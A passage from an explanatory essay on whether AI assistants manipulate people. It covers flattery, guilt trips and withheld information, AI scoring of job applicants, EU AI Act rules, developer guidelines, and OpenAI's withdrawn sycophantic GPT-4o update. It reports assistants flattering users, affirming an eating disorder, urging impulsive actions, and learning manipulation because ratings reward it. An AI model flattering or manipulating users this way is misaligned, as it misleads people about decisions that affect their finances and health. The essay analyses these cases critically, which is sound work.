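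Carroll and colleagues worry that definitions without intent will include accidents, such as a system trying a harmful action once at random. Tarsney's standard doesn't require intent, which is an advantage because a misleading reply does the same damage whether or not anyone meant it. But it treats flattery and honest mistakes alike, although they need different remedies. Better information would correct the mistake about the job market, but it wouldn't stop an assistant from flattering people if its training rewards flattery.

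Harm is a better guide to how serious manipulation is than to whether it happened. One test of harm is whether the user would have been better off without the reply, but the answer depends on what she would have done instead. She might also resign because of the praise and do very well. Sunstein would still call the praise manipulative, just as a salesperson can manipulate someone into buying a car they end up enjoying.

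### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) says that covert influence is more likely to be manipulative, but that guilt trips don't fit this pattern. Nagging doesn't either, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a teenager who openly wants a new phone and nags a parent for it.

Defenders of the hidden-influence account reply that an open appeal leaves the decision to the person. If the user could resist the guilt remark but stays in her job anyway, she has acted on a bad reason. If she couldn't resist it, the assistant coerced her. Carroll and colleagues similarly hold that people who are aware of an influence have been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't.

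This leaves out the common case in which the user recognises the guilt trip, thinks it unfair, and stays because she can't bear the feeling. This isn't coercion in the usual sense of leaving someone with only one acceptable option, because she is still free to resign. A theory Noggle proposed in 2025 covers this case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory holds that manipulation works by causing mistakes, and that acting against one's own better judgement is a mistake, just as holding a false belief is. It's less clear that all nagging and peer pressure work this way, since giving in to a persistent teenager may be quite sensible.

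Secrecy therefore seems to be a common sign of manipulation but not a requirement. Even so, a guilt trip from an assistant may be less open than one from a colleague. A colleague who complains about the extra work has an obvious reason to want the user to stay. The assistant loses nothing if the user leaves, so the user can't tell what purpose its remark serves.

Hidden influence does not seem to be the whole problem, since disclosing the influence may not remove it. Warning labels made people more sceptical of an affirming assistant without clearly changing how right they felt. If manipulation were only a matter of hiding the influence, the labelled assistant would be less manipulative even if it influenced people just as much.

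A defender could answer that the labels were too general. A user who knows that an assistant often flatters people still doesn't know whether her own plan deserves praise. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tests a more specific disclosure, an interface that points out manipulative tactics during conversations about advice. The paper measures whether people's beliefs shift, which is a better test than asking whether they noticed the tactics.

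Sunstein argues that transparency is usually necessary but not enough. If a cinema announced that its previews contained subliminal advertisements, viewers could still object, because they would know about the influence but have no way to resist it while watching. The freelancer has more options, because she can ask the assistant to check her budget or list the plan's weaknesses. A warning is more useful if it tells her to do so.

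### Whether an assistant can stay neutral

An assistant that gives no opinion, in order to avoid manipulating people, still influences them. Cheng and colleagues report that people often took neutral replies as approval. If an assistant cheerfully helps a user write her resignation letter, she may conclude that it sees no problem with her plan to quit.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that choosing one influence over another can be manipulative even when influence is unavoidable, though some people disagree. It gives the example of a man on a crowded subway train to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, but this doesn't excuse him for deliberately pushing a rival candidate out just as the doors close.

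Sunstein makes a related point about default rules, such as enrolling workers in a pension plan unless they opt out. People can't do without defaults, he argues, so choosing one isn't manipulative if officials don't hide or suppress anything. By this standard, an assistant may leave the decision to the user, but it must not withhold a warning about her savings because its developer has found that warnings lower its ratings. Noggle also counts deliberate omissions as manipulation, for example when a charity doesn't mention that most donations pay for salaries and other overheads.

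Treating all intentional influence as manipulation would go too far. Carroll and colleagues point out that it would condemn software that puts maths exercises in the best order for learning. The software is meant to change what students believe about maths, and students may have asked for that.

An assistant that doesn't want to judge the plan can say so and add that declining to judge doesn't mean it approves. It will still influence the user, but she will be less likely to take its response as a verdict on the plan.

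### Whether flattery can be harmless if people want it

The user may have already decided to resign and want encouragement the night before. Cohen (2018) notes in *Manipulation and Deception* that people sometimes cooperate when someone openly manipulates their emotions. Sunstein gives the example of an alcoholic who asks his wife to use any technique she can think of, including manipulation, to help him quit.

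Sunstein thinks consent can justify manipulation, but that it is still manipulation. In *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, a reply to critics, Sunstein (2016) separates the questions of what manipulation is, what is wrong with it and when it is justified. On Noggle's account, praise isn't manipulative at all if nerves make the user underrate a plan that the speaker thinks is good, because the praise brings her closer to an accurate view.

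Someone who asks for encouragement hasn't consented to a false answer about whether her savings will last. Telling her "You've planned this well" can be kind the night before she resigns, but it can mislead her a month earlier, when she is still deciding.

Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand how they want a system to influence them, and afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. The first answer is more reliable, because flattery that changed someone's view may also have made them approve of the change.

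### When an assessor says nothing

An assessor can also change people without commenting on them. Job applicants play down their creativity when they think the AI assessing them favours logic, and some freelancers undervalue their work because they fear a penalty from an algorithm with secret rules.

Machine-learning researchers sometimes describe the people being evaluated as the ones doing the manipulating. Carroll and colleagues use "strategic manipulation" to mean that people adjust their behaviour to get a better result from a system. Much of this is ordinary impression management. An interviewer learns little about what someone is like every day from seeing them dressed up, but it would be odd to call dressing up manipulation. Sunstein says that everyone expects job applicants to try to be liked, although this doesn't excuse every method.

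Whether the assessor manipulates the applicants is a harder question. Philosophers distinguish between changing how people think and changing the situation they face. In an example from Joel Rudinow, a man who wants to be admitted to a psychiatric ward pretends to be suicidal in front of a police officer. The officer believes him and takes him to the hospital. The psychiatrist doesn't believe him, but hospital rules require her to admit him. The man deceived the officer, but he only changed the psychiatrist's options.

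A published scoring rule changes people's options, because they know what it rewards and can decide whether to comply. A secret rule also changes their options, but they have to guess what it rewards, so their response depends on beliefs that may be false. Under the hidden-influence account of manipulation, scoring job applicants by a secret rule is a borderline case. Applicants know that the score affects them but not what it rewards, and the employer may be keeping the rule secret only to prevent cheating.

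On Noggle's account, that kind of secrecy isn't manipulation, because nobody is trying to lead applicants astray. It would be different if a platform kept its rules vague because anxious freelancers accept lower pay. On Sunstein's account, applicants may deliberate a lot but lack the facts to do it well. Klenk's account is the strictest, since an employer who doesn't care how applicants change themselves to suit the software might count as manipulating them. "Careless" or "unfair" may describe that employer better.

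A system can have an incentive to change people's behaviour even if nobody wants it to. Carroll and colleagues note that recommendation algorithms may perform better by making users more predictable. The same could be true of scoring systems, because the predictions in Bauer and Gill's investment game became more accurate when people knew about them. A developer who tested several systems on real users and kept the one with the most accurate predictions might unknowingly choose the one that did most to make people behave as predicted.

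Explaining the criteria removes some of the guesswork, and it reduced embellishment in the experiments by Lakhiwal and colleagues, but applicants are still under pressure to change. If they know that an AI rewards smiling, they still have a reason to force a smile. The influence is no longer hidden, but they can still object that smiling has little to do with the job.

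## What laws and AI developers' rules say about judging and influencing people

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025, so the EU has had to settle on a working test for manipulation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that lawmakers kept the ban unchanged when they revised the Act in July 2026.

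### The ban on manipulation

The ban applies only if a system meets every part of the test, and each part must plausibly lead to the next. The table applies the test to the assistant that gave unearned praise to a user who planned to go freelance with four months' savings. The middle column follows the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025).

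| Part of the test | What it means | Unearned praise for the freelancer's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Possibly deceptive, because it misleads her about the plan |
| Distorted behaviour | A substantial effect on what people do, whether or not anyone intended it | Met if she resigns because of the praise |
| Impaired decision | People are much less able to make an informed choice, and choose differently as a result | Met if the praise hides the risk from her |
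| Significant harm | Serious harm to health or finances, which has happened or is reasonably likely | Perhaps met if she runs out of money |

"Purposefully" is misleading here, because no human needs to have intended the manipulation. The Commission, citing Carroll and colleagues, says that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data. It says a system may also learn them because they earn high ratings from the people whose feedback trains it. The ban doesn't apply to incidental manipulation if the developer has taken suitable precautions against significant harm. This approach avoids the question of what software intends, and is close to Klenk's view that manipulators may not care whether they give people real reasons.

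The Commission describes manipulation as covert "in most cases", but the ban also covers techniques that people notice and can't resist. A guilt trip could therefore count as manipulation even if the user recognises it, which it wouldn't under the account by Susser and colleagues.

True information can count too, because the Commission borrows from EU consumer law, under which accurate information may still be misleading if the way it is presented distorts a person's decision. This could cover the assistant that held back news of layoffs until the freelancer was anxious. Regulators would normally ask how an average member of the affected group would respond, but they may consider a particular person when the system tailors its influence to individuals.

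Lawful persuasion falls outside the ban. The Commission describes a persuasive system as one that is open about its aims, gives relevant and accurate information, and helps people judge that information for themselves. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Consent can also matter. For example, a language course that uses subliminal techniques isn't manipulative if learners know about them and freely agree. The Commission adds that persuasion tends to benefit both sides, but this is a weaker test because an honest sales pitch may mainly benefit the seller.

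Because the ban requires significant harm, it doesn't cover most of what experiments on chat assistants have measured. The Commission gives the example of a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The ban doesn't cover it, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit is larger. Developers may also make a companion app appealing, provided it isn't likely to cause serious harm or an unhealthy dependency.

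Regulators may consider how many people a system affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether small effects build up over time. But the Commission says the effect on each individual must still be significant. So an assistant that made millions of users slightly less willing to apologise would probably be legal under this part of the Act. EU consumer law has no such threshold, but it covers only commercial practices.

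The Commission mentions effects on how people form values and opinions, but a change in values would not be enough for a ban either. The Act requires a decision that the person would not otherwise have made, and harm that follows from it. If an assistant taught someone to value loyalty less, regulators would need to show what the person did as a result and whom it seriously harmed.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. It has had few opportunities to do so. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that, about a year after the Act's bans took effect, no regulator had announced any action under them.

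### The ban on inferring emotions

A separate ban, which doesn't require proof of harm, prohibits employers and educational institutions from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission also applies it to job applicants and prospective students, because they have less power than the employer or institution.

The Commission reads the ban as covering only inferences from the body and its movements, such as facial expressions, voice or typing rhythm, so software may judge the mood of a written answer. It may detect that somebody is smiling, but it may not conclude that the person is happy. A university may track students' eyes during an online exam to catch cheating, but not to find out who is anxious. A call centre may use AI to detect anger in its customers' voices but not in its employees'.

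The ban could make some of the interview software that researchers have studied illegal in the EU. Lakhiwal and colleagues told some applicants that an AI would look for facial expressions and verbal sentiment. Whether such a system is legal would depend on what it infers from the expressions. A score for a trait such as compassion is harder to classify. A trait isn't a passing emotion, but the Commission warns against evading the ban by calling an emotion an "attitude".

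The Act says one reason for the ban is that the technology is unreliable, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. The ban doesn't remove the pressure to perform, though, because an employer might still legally use software that only counts smiles.

### Who has to tell whom

The Act lists AI systems that evaluate job applicants, employees, students and borrowers as "high-risk", which makes them legal but subject to extra duties. The duty to inform people falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, rather than the company that built it.

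The European Commission's page on *Article 26* sets out two duties to inform people. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Anyone who uses a listed system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people. Neither duty includes explaining what the system rewards.

According to the European Commission's page on *Article 86*, someone who suffers a seriously adverse decision based on a high-risk system's output has the right to ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. People receive this explanation only if they request it after the decision has been made.

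Lawmakers have postponed the duties in Article 26. In the revised Act, the start date for the listed uses, which include hiring and education, moves from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices, it moves from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers didn't mention Article 86 in the postponement, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026. But the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it's unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

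Two American laws require employers to tell candidates when AI is used to assess them. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers must have such software independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates who live in the city. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since 2020, requires employers who use AI to analyse recorded interviews to notify applicants and get their consent.

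| Rule | When people learn about the AI | What they learn about the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26, workers | Before the employer starts using it | Nothing required |
| AI Act, Article 26, anyone subject to a decision | No time specified | Nothing required |
| AI Act, Article 86 | After the decision, on request | The main elements of the decision |
| New York City | At least ten business days before use | The qualifications and characteristics the software will assess |
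| Illinois | Before the interview | How the AI works and the general types of characteristics it uses |

### Notice with and without the criteria

As Goergen and colleagues point out, these laws make more people aware that an AI is assessing them, and that awareness leads applicants to describe themselves as more analytical. An employer that obeys the law may therefore get a less accurate picture of its applicants than one that doesn't tell them about the AI.

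Hiding the use of an algorithm is a poor solution even for the employer. Applicants may suspect one anyway, as many of Equalture's did, and then they also have to guess its criteria.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people can't challenge an unfair or mistaken decision if they don't know why an algorithm made it. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, welcomes Article 86 but argues that it will probably add little in practice, because EU data protection law already contains a similar right and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems.

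What a notice says may matter more than whether there is one. In experiments by Lakhiwal and colleagues, people embellished less when they knew roughly what the AI would look for than when they knew only that it would assess them. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires only that people be told about the AI, whereas Illinois also requires a general explanation of how it works. An employer in the EU could avoid the extra embellishment by explaining more than the Act requires, but an explanation under Article 86 would come too late to affect the interview.

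Nobody seems to have tested the notices that employers send, and applicants may not read them as carefully as participants read a researcher's instructions. New York's ten business days' notice also gives applicants time to rehearse. Explaining the criteria won't stop applicants from adapting, because someone who learns that an AI rates teamwork will talk about teamwork. That is less of a problem if the job requires teamwork than if everyone tries to sound logical because of a mistaken belief about AI.

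### What developers tell their assistants

These notice laws do not determine whether a chat assistant should praise or criticise a user's plan. Developers decide that, and two of them publish their rules. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from Claude. OpenAI's Model Spec, revised several times in 2025, does the same for ChatGPT, with more worked examples and an explicit ranking of which instructions override others.

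Both documents reject flattery. The constitution rules out even white lies, such as claiming to love an unwanted present, and says Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". The Model Spec tells the assistant not to change its position just to agree with the user, and to give constructive criticism when people ask for feedback on their work. Under either document, if the freelancer asks what the assistant thinks, it should tell her that four months is a short time to find clients.

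It's less clear what the assistant should do if she asks only for help with her resignation letter. Anthropic considers it a fault to lecture people who haven't asked for moral guidance, and OpenAI tells its assistant not to be preachy when it declines a request. But in its constitution, Anthropic also wants Claude to volunteer information that the user would probably want. A sentence about her savings would qualify, but a paragraph about what she owes her colleagues would be closer to a lecture.

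On disputed political and moral questions, both companies want a balanced account by default, but they describe the assistant differently. The constitution treats Claude as having values and views of its own, which it should generally not volunteer on divisive subjects. If a user asks directly, Claude may decline to share its view while admitting that it has one. Under the Model Spec, the assistant should take an objective point of view and have no agenda of its own. Anthropic's approach is more candid if the model does lean one way, but users who are told that it has an undisclosed opinion may try to guess it.

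The Model Spec and Claude's constitution also use different tests for manipulation. The Model Spec forbids the assistant to steer users towards its own agenda, including by concealing relevant facts or emphasising them selectively. The constitution allows Claude to influence people through evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable telling the person how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong.

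Withholding the news of the layoffs until the freelancer was anxious would fail both tests. Praising her plan just to please her is harder to judge by a rule about agendas, because the assistant may not have one. The Model Spec covers this case mainly through its separate rule against sycophancy. The constitution's check applies more directly, since "I said that because you would like it" would be awkward to disclose. An open guilt trip could pass that check, but it would break the rule about emotional appeals if the guilt were undeserved.

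### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A written rule against flattery doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI already had such a rule in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too flattering.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the several already used to score the model's replies during training. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

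A small change in weights can be enough to do this. Suppose the main signal gives honest criticism 8 points and flattery 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If users' ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the total rewards are:

honest criticism: 8(1 − *w*) + 5*w* = 8 − 3*w*

flattery: 6(1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 6 + 3*w*

Training favours honest criticism when *w* is below one third and flattery when it is above. The numbers are invented, but they show how a model can shift noticeably towards flattery without anyone having decided that it should.

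OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and users soon complained of extravagant praise. One post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, quoted the model as telling a user "You are divine and chosen", and called this manipulation. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a more worrying example from Bloomberg, in which somebody pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it supplied them. OpenAI itself says that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. These examples don't show how often the model behaved this way or what users did afterwards.

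By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI had missed some warnings. Its automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, and it decided to trust the users' reaction. This was a poor safeguard because user approval had helped cause the problem.

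The EU's ban on manipulation had applied for almost three months by then, but the update shows how hard the ban would be to use against flattery. OpenAI apparently didn't intend the effect, but lack of intent wouldn't by itself be a defence. A regulator could have asked whether OpenAI had taken suitable precautions, since it had discussed the risk but didn't test for it. But the regulator would also have had to show that the flattery was likely to change people's decisions and seriously harm them.

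OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, consider letting volunteers try models early, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead. This should help when people come to regret advice that pleased them at the time. It would help less when someone's view of their own conduct had changed, because that person might remain satisfied. OpenAI also planned to let users choose between several personalities, which would give them more control over how the assistant treats them and let them choose one that agrees with them more.
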